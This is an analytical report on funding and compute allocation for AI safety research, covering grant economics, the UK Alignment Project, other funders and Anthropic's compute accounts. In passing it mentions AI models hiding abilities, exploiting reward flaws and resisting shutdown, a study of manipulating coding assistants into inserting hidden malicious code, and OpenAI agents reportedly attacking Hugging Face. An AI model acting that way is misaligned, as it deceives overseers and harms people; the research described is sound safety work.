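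Targeted research may still be worth its high price. Myers found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra expense. He also points out that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change their laboratory's focus. A six-month retraining grant, with no papers due at the end, might get a scientist to change direction for less money than a research grant that requires results from the start.

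### How narrowly to define the topic

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied US Air Force grants to small firms. In conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

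Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the ranking determined who won. Firms just above the cut-off are very similar to those just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before. An open award raised a firm's chances as follows.

| Outcome | Increase, percentage points | Increase relative to the sample average |
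|---|---|---|
| Later defence contract outside the grant programme | 11.4 | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | 12 | 178% |
| A patent | 8.9 | 79% |
| A highly original patent | 7 | 194% |

Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these. They did make a firm more likely to win another grant from the same programme, which suggests that narrow topics lead firms to specialise in winning narrow grants.

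Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, but Howell and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that better applicants explain the difference. The effect of open awards did not come from the younger or smaller firms, and it also appeared among firms that had previously entered conventional competitions. In addition, conventional awards increased patenting when the topic was less specific.

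Open awards worked partly because firms could adapt products they were already developing for private customers, then show investors that the Air Force was interested. Many safety researchers have no such product and no large potential customer, so they may not see the same effects on investment and contracts.

There is also a tension with Myers's results. An open call avoids the difficulty of changing topic by letting researchers continue with what they know, but for the same reason it may redirect them very little. If a funder invites any idea that could make AI safer, capability researchers can relabel their existing plans. A possible compromise is to specify the problem and leave the method open. For instance, a funder could ask for ways to detect when a model hides its abilities, without saying whether researchers should examine its answers or its internal computations. The result for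 less specific conventional topics gives this approach some support.

### When the money goes into pay

Funding can attract people to a subject without increasing the total amount of research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) observes that most research spending goes on salaries, while the number of scientists responds little to pay. Using US survey data on wages, he finds that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concludes that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

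Differences between occupations make this more convincing. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, reports that mechanical and electrical engineers also earned more when defence spending rose, while civil, mining and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not. If general economic growth had caused the increase, the second group's pay should have risen too.

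How much new funding raises pay and how much adds researchers depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by one per cent. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who earn $300,000 each, and funders increase the total salary budget by 20 per cent, from $30 million to $36 million.

| Elasticity of supply | Researchers afterwards | Pay afterwards |
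|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $360,000 |
| 0.5 | 106 | $339,000 |
| 3 | 115 | $314,000 |

In the middle row, the budget grows by 20 per cent and the number of researchers by only 6 per cent.

The supply of researchers is more elastic for a single field than for research as a whole, because people can move in from neighbouring fields. Funding AI safety alone might therefore increase the number of safety researchers substantially, mostly by drawing them from capability research. A general subsidy for AI research can't recruit as many people this way, because safety and capability research would compete for the same staff, and more of the money would go into higher pay.

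Goolsbee sees a drawback for companies that receive no government money, which still have to pay more for scientists and so do less research. This could be a benefit to a funder that thinks companies do too much capability research. But a safety fund would have this effect only if it were large enough to raise pay across the industry, and higher pay could also make it harder for universities and charities to keep their safety researchers.

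Training more people avoids part of the problem, because students have less specialised knowledge to abandon than established researchers, but a doctorate takes years. Romer (2000), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, suggests that the way universities are organised limits how far the supply of scientists can respond, and considers programmes to increase it.

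### Whether private money follows

Public funding can also lead companies to spend more of their own money on research, which economists call crowding in. Howell and colleagues cite several studies of this effect in defence research, including work by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen. They also cite Belenzon and Cioaca, who show that government research contracts draw in private investment because the winner may later sell to the government without competition.

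Higher private spending doesn't always mean more private research. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers at $300,000 each, and public funding elsewhere pushes pay up by 10 per cent. If the company keeps 95 of them, its spending rises from $30 million to $31.4 million while it does 5 per cent less research. An analyst who looked only at spending would report crowding in. Also counting researchers or results would reveal the decline.

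Belenzon and Cioaca's explanation also matters for AI safety, because it depends on companies expecting a future buyer. A grant for a new safety test gives a company little reason to invest its own money if nobody will pay for the test afterwards. If the government also promised to buy only AI systems that pass such tests, companies would have a commercial reason to develop the tests and systems that pass them.

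### What carries over to AI researchers

None of these studies followed AI researchers, who can often change topic more easily than biologists. A researcher who moves from improving a model's programming skills to testing whether it would sabotage code can keep the same chips, models and most of the same software. Myers's fourfold figure may therefore be too high for moves like this, but it could be about right for bigger ones, such as from designing faster training methods to proving theorems about how AI systems behave.

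Researchers who can switch topics easily can also switch back easily. A biologist who has bought equipment for a new topic has a reason to stay with it after the grant ends, while an AI researcher can return to capability work within weeks. The effect lasted four to five years at NIH but could fade sooner in AI.

Pay is the larger obstacle for researchers who work at companies. Myers estimated how much research funding it takes to attract scientists, most of whom keep their university jobs either way, but a company researcher who moves to a grant-funded post may give up most of their salary. If the company pays $900,000 a year and the post pays $200,000 (both assumed), matching the company's salary would take a subsidy of $700,000 a year, or 350 per cent of the post's pay. Fifty such moves would cost $35 million a year, as much as NSF's whole five-year award for running NAIRR. Some researchers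 would move for less because they care about safety or want to publish freely.

Free compute may attract people whom a modest salary would not, because it lets them run experiments they couldn't otherwise do outside a company. In this respect it is more like the research budgets Myers studied than like pay. But if people who can run the experiments are scarce, cheaper compute makes each of them more valuable to employers, who may compete by raising salaries. Part of a compute subsidy would then go to higher pay, as Goolsbee found for research grants.

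This limit would matter less if AI systems took over much of the research, as in the period Gan models. Funders could then increase research effort directly by supplying compute, and would have to persuade fewer people to change direction. The systems' operators would still have to choose between capability and safety work, and the difference in returns between the two would be much the same as it is for human researchers now.

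A funder that ranks its applicants could measure how far funding changes what researchers work on. It would compare researchers who narrowly won compute for safety work with those who narrowly missed it, looking at what each group was working on one, three and five years later. It could also use data on their employers and pay to find out whether the winners had come from capability research and how much of the money had gone into salaries.

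## How grants and free compute steer safety research

Safety researchers outside the large AI companies depend heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

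These totals combine technical safety research, security work and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people). A narrower definition gives a much smaller figure. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only the foundation's technical projects on oversight and alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It arrived at about $12 million for 2024, one-fourteenth of the foundation's own total. (The foundation is also Transformer's main funder.)

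Other funders give much less. The main government programme is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests AI models. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first awards in February 2026. Companies contribute to the project (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*) and also pay for outside work through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Smaller foundation programmes include Founders Pledge's grants (*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*) and Astralis Foundation's call for policy research (*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*). The funders reported the sums below themselves.

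| Funder | Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| UK AISI and partners | £27 million, first round of the Alignment Project | Alignment, and control of systems that may misbehave |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million, already part of the £27 million | Independent alignment research |
| Frontier Model Forum | Over $5 million to 11 recipients | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, synthetic content |
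| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million, call closing in October 2026 | Policy work on countries other than the US and China |
| Founders Pledge | Over $1 million in the first half of 2026 | Projects on the risks of the most advanced AI |

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from public bodies, foundations and companies. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could get grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, and private investment if they wanted to turn their work into a business. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, which brought the total to £27 million.

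The call asked two questions. How can people stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to (called control)? And how can they design systems that don't try in the first place? UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* splits these into problems for different disciplines, each with its own page:

- *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for proofs of when a person or a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one, and when that is impossible.
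- *Learning Theory* asks how training affects what a model does in situations it has not met before.
- *Cognitive Science* covers the errors people make when they rate a model's answers, since developers train models on those ratings.
- *Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, includes ways to tell when a model is lying.
- *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for tests of work that people find hard to check.
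- *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* deals with models that exploit flaws in their rewards or hide what they can do.

This design addresses the obstacle that Myers measured in biomedicine, where scientists wanted far more money to take up topics further from their earlier work. For a complexity theorist, proving theorems about AI supervision is a smaller change than learning to run experiments on language models.

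UK AISI chose areas because it thought safety researchers underrated them. It described some in much more detail than others, especially methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. It told applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance. But a convincing proposal is easier to write when someone has already broken the problem into parts, so the institute's own interests probably influenced what people proposed.

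The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications. The average grant works out at about £450,000. The winners came from only eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a statement from DSIT, the institute's parent ministry.

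Three of the winning projects show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour changes if its designers make it forget things.
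- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

The Stanford team will also look at whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, a safety grant will have paid for capability research too. Predictable training could be valuable for safety, so this isn't a reason to reject the project, but it means that not all of the £27 million is a net gain for safety relative to capability.

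UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. NAIRR's reviewers mostly ask if a team can use its computing hours well. The British criteria focus more on the purpose of the research, and applicants have to explain who could use the findings. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a specialist's help, before a separate panel made the final assessment. This help could matter a great deal to newcomers, who may have a good idea but not know which version would be useful for safety.

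The guidance also lets each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria, so companies could in principle favour research that suits them. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its money does not affect the selection process and only pays for more of the projects that have passed it. OpenAI's contribution became public the day before the first awards, which makes influence on that round less likely.

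In February 2026 the institute and the ministry promised a second round in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. This is awkward for a programme meant to attract people from other fields, because a mathematician who spent the first half of 2026 preparing a proposal had nowhere to submit it, and a winner whose grant runs out can't count on another from the same source.

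### How the wording of a call changes the work

A funder can change what researchers study without changing its budget. NAIRR's first call in 2024 emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and later calls accepted a much wider range of AI research. As a hypothetical example, suppose a call offers 100,000 GPU-hours and receives 40 safety proposals of equal size and quality. If the funder then opens the call to all subjects and receives 160 comparable proposals on other topics, the expected allocation for safety research falls from 100,000 hours to 20,000, even though nobody decided to cut it.

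Safety's actual share of NAIRR projects is harder to establish. In its review of the first two years, NSF described five projects, two of which fit the original theme. In one, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. The other is a shared service for studying the inner workings of large language models. The remaining three identify farm pests, plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer and test whether AI systems can untie knots in a simulation. NSF picked these projects to show NAIRR's breadth, so they cannot be used to estimate safety's share, but they do show the kinds of work that safety proposals now compete with for the same GPU-hours.

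The British institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its grants from before and after the change, described in UK AISI's *Grants*, differ in emphasis. The earlier Systemic Safety Grants funded work to make society more resilient to AI, such as studies of how AI systems interact with economic and social institutions. UK AISI chose 20 of over 300 applications. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on what the institute called AI security challenges, such as cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

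The first call would have been easier to answer for a sociologist who studies how hospitals come to depend on AI, and the second for a specialist in breaking into computer systems. But the difference is smaller than the names suggest. The Challenge Fund's call also mentioned failures in hospitals, financial markets and energy grids, and the fund accepted other proposals on safe AI. UK AISI still lists societal resilience among its areas of work. Less than six months after changing its name, the institute launched its largest programme on alignment, a central subject in safety research, and described it as protecting "our collective security".

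The British government kept paying for alignment research but changed its justification to security. That change can still affect individual projects. A proposal about AI systems that resist being switched off fits easily under security, but one about AI systems that give worse medical advice to some groups of patients does not, even though both concern harm.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. It mainly tests models and develops standards, so the change affected grants to outside researchers less directly than a similar change at NSF would have.

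The Challenge Fund also asked for research that would not happen without its money. This is the right requirement, but applicants can easily claim to meet it, and reviewers can hardly check whether the claim is true.

### Cash, credits and shared models

The Alignment Project offers cash and cloud credits together, and the proportion affects which teams benefit most. Suppose, with made-up figures, that two teams each receive £300,000 in cash and £150,000 in credits. A team of theorists needs only £10,000 of compute, so the package is worth £310,000 to it. A team that runs experiments would have spent £200,000 on compute anyway, so the package is worth the full £450,000. An all-cash grant would be worth £450,000 to both. Paying partly in credits therefore favours experiments, even when reviewers treat both teams equally.

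Amazon's £5 million in credits is generous by university standards. It buys about 2.2 million GPU-hours, assuming $3 per GPU-hour and the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. Split equally among the 60 projects, that would be about 37,000 hours each, less than the roughly 58,000 needed to train the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. This is plenty for testing and adapting existing models, but few teams could train a substantial model of their own with it.

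Rented chips also steer researchers towards open models, because the largest AI companies don't let outsiders download the weights of their best systems. Researchers can use the chips to examine and retrain a model they have downloaded. If they instead have credits for a company's model, they can send it questions and read the answers, but usually can't see the computations in between. These credits suit studies of behaviour, such as whether a model gives dangerous advice, but are little use for interpretability.

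NSF's National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, offers a cheaper way to study the inside of large open models. It keeps a model loaded on its own machines, and researchers send it short programs that record or change the model's internal values while the model processes text. Without such a service, every team has to load its own copy. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Twenty teams with their own copies would occupy 200 chips, most of them idle while the researchers analyzed their results. If the teams took turns on one copy, ten chips might be enough.

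The service uses compute from NAIRR and from DeltaAI, a publicly funded cluster in Illinois. It makes one type of experiment very cheap, so researchers will probably run more experiments of that type. It is much less useful to a team that wants to retrain a model, for instance to test whether a safety measure survives further training.

Some safety research requires chips that the researchers control. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reserves its GPU cluster for safety research and lets researchers use it for free. They still have to find funding for their own salaries, so the cluster is most useful to people who already have a university post or a doctoral scholarship.

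Cash can pay salaries, and it is the only form of support that helps theoretical research much. It is also more likely than compute to reach people outside computer science. ARIA, a British public agency that funds high-risk research, lists teams in mathematics and formal verification (proving that a system meets a specification) in its *Funded projects*. An offer of GPU-hours would attract few of these researchers.

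Payment terms also affect the choice of research. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. A small charity that spends £40,000 a month may need £80,000 of its own before the first payment arrives. A university can easily cover this, but a new organisation may not be able to. The institute will consider one advance payment only in exceptional cases.

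Milestones also favour research with early results. Suppose a funder must choose between two projects that cost the same. One is a set of tests with an 80 per cent chance of producing results worth £1 million within nine months. The other is a three-year attempt to prove something about AI supervision, with a 20 per cent chance of a result worth £10 million. The expected values are £800,000 and £2 million, so a funder maximising expected value should choose the proof. But the proof has an 80 per cent chance of producing nothing, and the researchers would have little to report each month. The Alignment Project funded theory despite these drawbacks, but a researcher who needs a renewal after one year still has a good reason to propose the tests.

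### Compute, people or access to the best models

Coefficient Giving thinks people are the main shortage. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own giving. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar shortage across the whole field, with dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years and only a tiny number of advisers able to find and check opportunities.

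The Alignment Project turned away more than 700 applicants, which seems to contradict this. But most of them may not have had a good enough project, and the number of rejections doesn't show how much useful work a larger budget would buy. The 41 teams that were shortlisted and then rejected are more informative. At the average grant of £450,000, funding all of them would have cost about £18 million, or roughly 2.5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If those projects were worth funding, the field hardly lacked the money, but a funder still had to notice them and decide to support them.

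When a field has more money than researchers to spend it on, pay tends to rise, as Goolsbee found for government research spending. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries as well as more compute. Part of the sixfold growth in its giving will therefore go to higher pay for people who already worked on safety. This has some value because it may keep them from moving to an AI company, but safety research will grow less than the funding does.

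Safety researchers also need access to the strongest models, which money alone doesn't secure. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are best placed to do alignment research that needs such models and a lot of compute, and that outsiders should pursue independent and conceptual work. This division makes some sense because a university can't match OpenAI's computing power, but it also suits OpenAI by leaving the company to study its own products. Outsiders can do useful work on those products when a company gives them access. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

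Compute would become a more important limit if AI systems could do part of the research. Suppose a hypothetical field has 500 researchers and 10 million GPU-hours, and each safety project takes one researcher a year and 20,000 GPU-hours. The field can complete 500 projects, and more compute alone would not increase that number. If AI agents took over half of each researcher's work and this raised the compute needed to 40,000 GPU-hours per project, the same researchers could handle 1,000 projects but would have enough compute for only 250. Keeping them all busy would take 40 million GPU-hours.

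Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, is betting on this change. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The money is for researchers, tokens from AI models that help with the reasoning, and GPUs for small and medium experiments. If Resolution spent the full $52 million on GPUs at $3 an hour, it would get about 17 million GPU-hours, enough to run nearly 2,000 chips for a year.

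Resolution wants to automate theory first, because it is often easier to tell whether a mathematical argument is correct than whether a better test score means a safer model. This is a reasonable place to start. But while a computer can check a proof, people with good judgement would still have to decide whether its assumptions describe a real AI system, and the field is short of such people. Resolution itself says all its bets could fail.

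When a funder doesn't know whether a project will be short of people or compute, it makes sense to hold back part of the grant until the recipient finds out. A fixed amount of cloud credits doesn't offer this flexibility, since a team that turns out to need another researcher can't use them to pay a salary.

### Do a few funders narrow the agenda?

When one foundation supplies most of the money, its opinions about which research is promising matter a great deal. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares 11 funders, using rough estimates that partly overlap. On those estimates, Coefficient Giving gave more than twice as much as the other ten combined in 2025 and will still give more than all of them combined in 2026. The Bulletin notes that the foundation usually finds projects through its own research instead of through applications, which makes it harder for an unknown researcher to get its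 attention.

A good but unusual idea is more likely to be funded when several funders judge it independently. If each of five funders has a 60 per cent chance of rejecting the idea, all five will reject it only about 8 per cent of the time. If the five always agree, the chance that all reject it stays at 60 per cent, the same as with one funder. Funders in this field don't judge independently, because they read the same papers, ask the same experts and sometimes share donors. The Bulletin lists Moskovitz, for example, among the initial backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that is separate from his own foundation.

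Some of the money is also tied to the companies whose products the researchers study. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Resolution expects large donations from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates that $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. That is far more than the field has ever spent, and Coefficient Giving says it is unclear how much will arrive or when.

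Donations from AI wealth would be largest when AI is advancing fastest. But they would fall if AI shares fell, even if the systems already in use were still dangerous. A researcher who thinks Anthropic or OpenAI should stop building new models may also reasonably want a funder whose wealth doesn't depend on those companies.

Coefficient Giving's supporters can argue that concentrated funding allows large, fast decisions. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million in 12 days to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage other mathematicians to work on AI safety. Applicants to the Alignment Project waited more than five months between the deadline and the public announcement of the winners, and its 60 grants together came to less than a quarter of the size of Resolution's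 grant.

However, faster approval means less scrutiny. A typical grant from the foundation now needs the approval of only one person besides the one who investigated it. That is fine for a small award, but the foundation could also spend a lot of money based on a mistaken theory of what makes AI safe before anyone outside had examined the theory.

Recipients can reduce their dependence on any one funder by raising money from several. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, did this, though Coefficient Giving is also among its main supporters. Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant for research elsewhere and wants other funders later. Both arrangements do little to help researchers whose ideas the largest funder dislikes.

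Governments could offer an alternative. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) proposed a Global Alignment Fund supported by the 11 countries that had set up AI safety institutes or promised to. He estimated that worldwide spending on alignment, including by companies, was less than $400 million a year, and calculated that one per cent of these governments' research budgets would raise it almost tenfold. That estimate is out of date, because one foundation now expects to commit more than twice as much on its own broad definition. The argument for a different kind of funder has become stronger since then. Fox adds that even if a large public effort failed, governments would learn that alignment may not be solvable in time. A private funder could learn this too, but might have more trouble persuading governments to act on it.

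### Sharing compute without competitive review

A more radical proposal is for funders to stop choosing between projects. They would instead buy chips, datasets and adapted models, and let every safety researcher use a fixed amount without applying. This would save time and let researchers try ideas that they would never have submitted or that reviewers would reject.

The saving could be substantial. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 first-stage applications took three days and each of the 101 full applications took another 15, applicants spent about 3,900 working days, or about 18 years of work. At £400 a day, that time is worth nearly £1.6 million, about 6 per cent of the money awarded, excluding reviewers' time. These assumptions may be too high or too low, and some of the effort was useful because planning a project improves it.

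One objection is that most of the compute would go to work the funder doesn't want, and another is that someone might use it to cause harm. Limiting each person's hours makes serious harm less likely, but a thousand small capability projects could still use up the pool. Supporters of the idea therefore accept a check on the type of research, as long as nobody judges its quality. Even this check is difficult, because *Safetywashing* found an overlap between safety scores and general capability, and applicants will label their work as safety research if that is all they need to do to qualify.

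Equal shares also limit the size of projects. If 500 researchers divide a million GPU-hours, each gets 2,000. That is enough to test small models, but a project that needs 50,000 hours would require 25 researchers' shares. Funders could set aside perhaps a tenth of their compute for small, automatic awards and review only the larger requests. NAIRR's start-up allocations already come close to this. In safety research, the automatic awards would be most valuable to students and people from other fields who want to find out whether they are good at the work before seeking a salary.

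## How firms divide the compute they buy

Researchers at a company that buys its own compute have to persuade their managers, rather than a public agency or a foundation, to give them GPU-hours. They have to show that an experiment is a better use of the hours than training the next model or serving another customer. Unlike a public agency, which also turns projects away, a company may lose sales when it approves one, so a safety experiment has to be worth more to the company than any other use of the chips.

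### The shadow price inside a firm

Suppose a company has contracted for 100,000 GPU-hours next month at $3 an hour and can't get more at short notice. Its staff propose five uses (all figures are assumed).

| Use | Hours wanted | Value to the company per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Serving existing customers | 40,000 | $14 |
| Training the next model | 40,000 | $12 |
| Safety test that catches errors customers complain about | 10,000 | $11 |
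| Serving new customers | 30,000 | $10 |
| Searching the model for hidden behaviour | 10,000 | $4 |

The company allocates its hours from the top of the list down. New customers get the last 10,000 hours and would have paid for another 20,000. One more hour would therefore be worth $10 to the company (its shadow price), even though the contract price is $3.

The search for hidden behaviour is worth $4 an hour to the company, which is more than the company pays for an hour of compute. The company would run the search if it had hours to spare, but it would have to give up other work worth $10 an hour, so it doesn't. If the results are worth another $16 an hour to people outside the company, the search is worth $20 an hour in total, more than anything else on the list earns.

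A general discount on compute wouldn't change how the company divides its hours. If a government paid half the contract price, the company would save $150,000, but it would have the same number of hours and each would be worth the same to it. A funder would have to pay for this particular search, at a rate of at least $6 an hour (the difference between $10 and $4), or $60,000 in total. A university team that can rent chips at $3 an hour would need only $30,000 of compute for the same work. So while companies are short of compute, it can be cheaper to buy safety research outside them, provided the team can get a suitable model.

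Over a year or two the company can order more chips, so the discount does matter. Suppose it has 150,000 hours and the same five proposals. All five fit, with 20,000 hours left over. If the company must pay for unused hours, the shadow price is zero, and it will run any experiment that has some value to it.

### What Anthropic's compute could earn

Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The table shows Tom's Hardware's breakdown of Anthropic's compute bill, based on the filing. The figures for free use and research are the outlet's estimates.

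| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 27% at most |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 66% |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | |

According to the filing, all of Anthropic's work draws on one pool of compute, but the company doesn't explain how it divides that pool. The company also says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. As in the example above, several uses compete for a pool that is too small for all of them.

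Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the shadow price of compute. The company took in $16.29 billion of revenue in the half-year from $2.38 billion of compute for paying customers, or about $6.80 per dollar of compute. After partner fees and marketing, about $5.50 is left. If a safety team takes $1 million of compute away from paying customers, the company therefore gives up roughly $5.5 million. This is an average, and the last customers served may bring in less than the typical one. But the loss is direct, because about 80 per cent of revenue comes from usage-based charges, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*.

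Anthropic still put most of its compute into research and internal use, and that share rose from about half to two-thirds in a year. Presumably its managers expected an hour of compute used for research to eventually be worth at least as much as an hour sold. Safety proposals therefore have to compete for compute with both customers and capability projects that the company values highly.

The shadow price can also fall. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and several of its largest contracts require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Growth is still fast, but it slowed from about 150 per cent to about 45 per cent a quarter. If demand levels off while new chips keep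 arriving, Anthropic will have chip hours it can't sell, and it will forgo little revenue by using them for research. Capability research would probably get most of those hours, rather than safety research, unless somebody decided otherwise.

### How much goes to safety

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how it uses its research compute. During one week in July, about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In research led by AI systems, the share was about 12 per cent.

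This is a large sum by the standards of public funding. If Anthropic spread its $5.93 billion evenly over 26 weeks, and all of it counted as AI research, 6 per cent would be about $14 million a week. Three weeks at that rate would exceed NSF's five-year award for running NAIRR. A year would come to about $700 million, compared with the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 to safety, security and training people. The estimate is rough because the July week fell just outside the accounting period and the $5.93 billion includes some internal use that isn't research.

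The share of research compute that a company reports as safety depends heavily on how it counts work that serves safety and capability equally. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted such work as capability. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, with 80 for capability, 6 for safety and 14 for work that serves both equally (the 80 and 14 are invented). Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6 per cent. It would be 13 per cent if the 14 units were split evenly, and 20 per cent if they all counted as safety. A company that wanted to look good would count them all as safety, so Anthropic's choice is to its credit.

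Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that governments or companies could use to limit capability research. They argue that it is better to count too much as capability than too little, because companies would otherwise relabel their projects. They also suggest ignoring activities that need little compute. This is sensible for limiting capability research, but a measure that left out those activities would be a poor guide to how much safety research a company does.

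Anthropic calls its figures conservative and adds that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on people. A safety project can also achieve a lot with little compute. In a safety experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine Claude agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared the results, using about $18,000 of compute over 800 agent-hours. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic spent about $18,000 on compute every half-minute in the first half of 2026, so a company could run many projects of this size without visibly changing the share of its compute that goes to safety.

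One week of data is also weak evidence of a trend. Suppose safety uses 6 of 100 units of research compute, and the next week the company moves 20 units from customers to a training run. Research compute rises to 120 units, so the safety share drops from 6 to 5 per cent although nobody has cut any safety work.

It isn't clear why the share was twice as high in research led by AI systems. Safety work may be easier to hand over to agents, or the largest training runs, which use a great deal of compute for capability, may mostly fall outside AI-led research. Only the first explanation gives reason to expect safety's share to rise as AI systems take over more research.

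Outsiders can't yet check any of these numbers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its GPU-hours and purpose, and publish the totals. They think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. Audits that accurate would detect capability research falling from 66 to 20 per cent of compute, as in their example, but would be of little use for checking a safety share of about 6 per cent.

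### What other companies disclose

Much less is known about the other large developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate combines research, training and serving customers, and doesn't show how OpenAI divides its compute among them.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through a journalist rather than an official filing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that they show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Even complete accounts would probably not show the share spent on safety, since Anthropic's don't. Companies report costs under headings such as research and sales, so a GPU-hour used to look for deception in a model goes under the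 same heading as one used to improve its mathematics.

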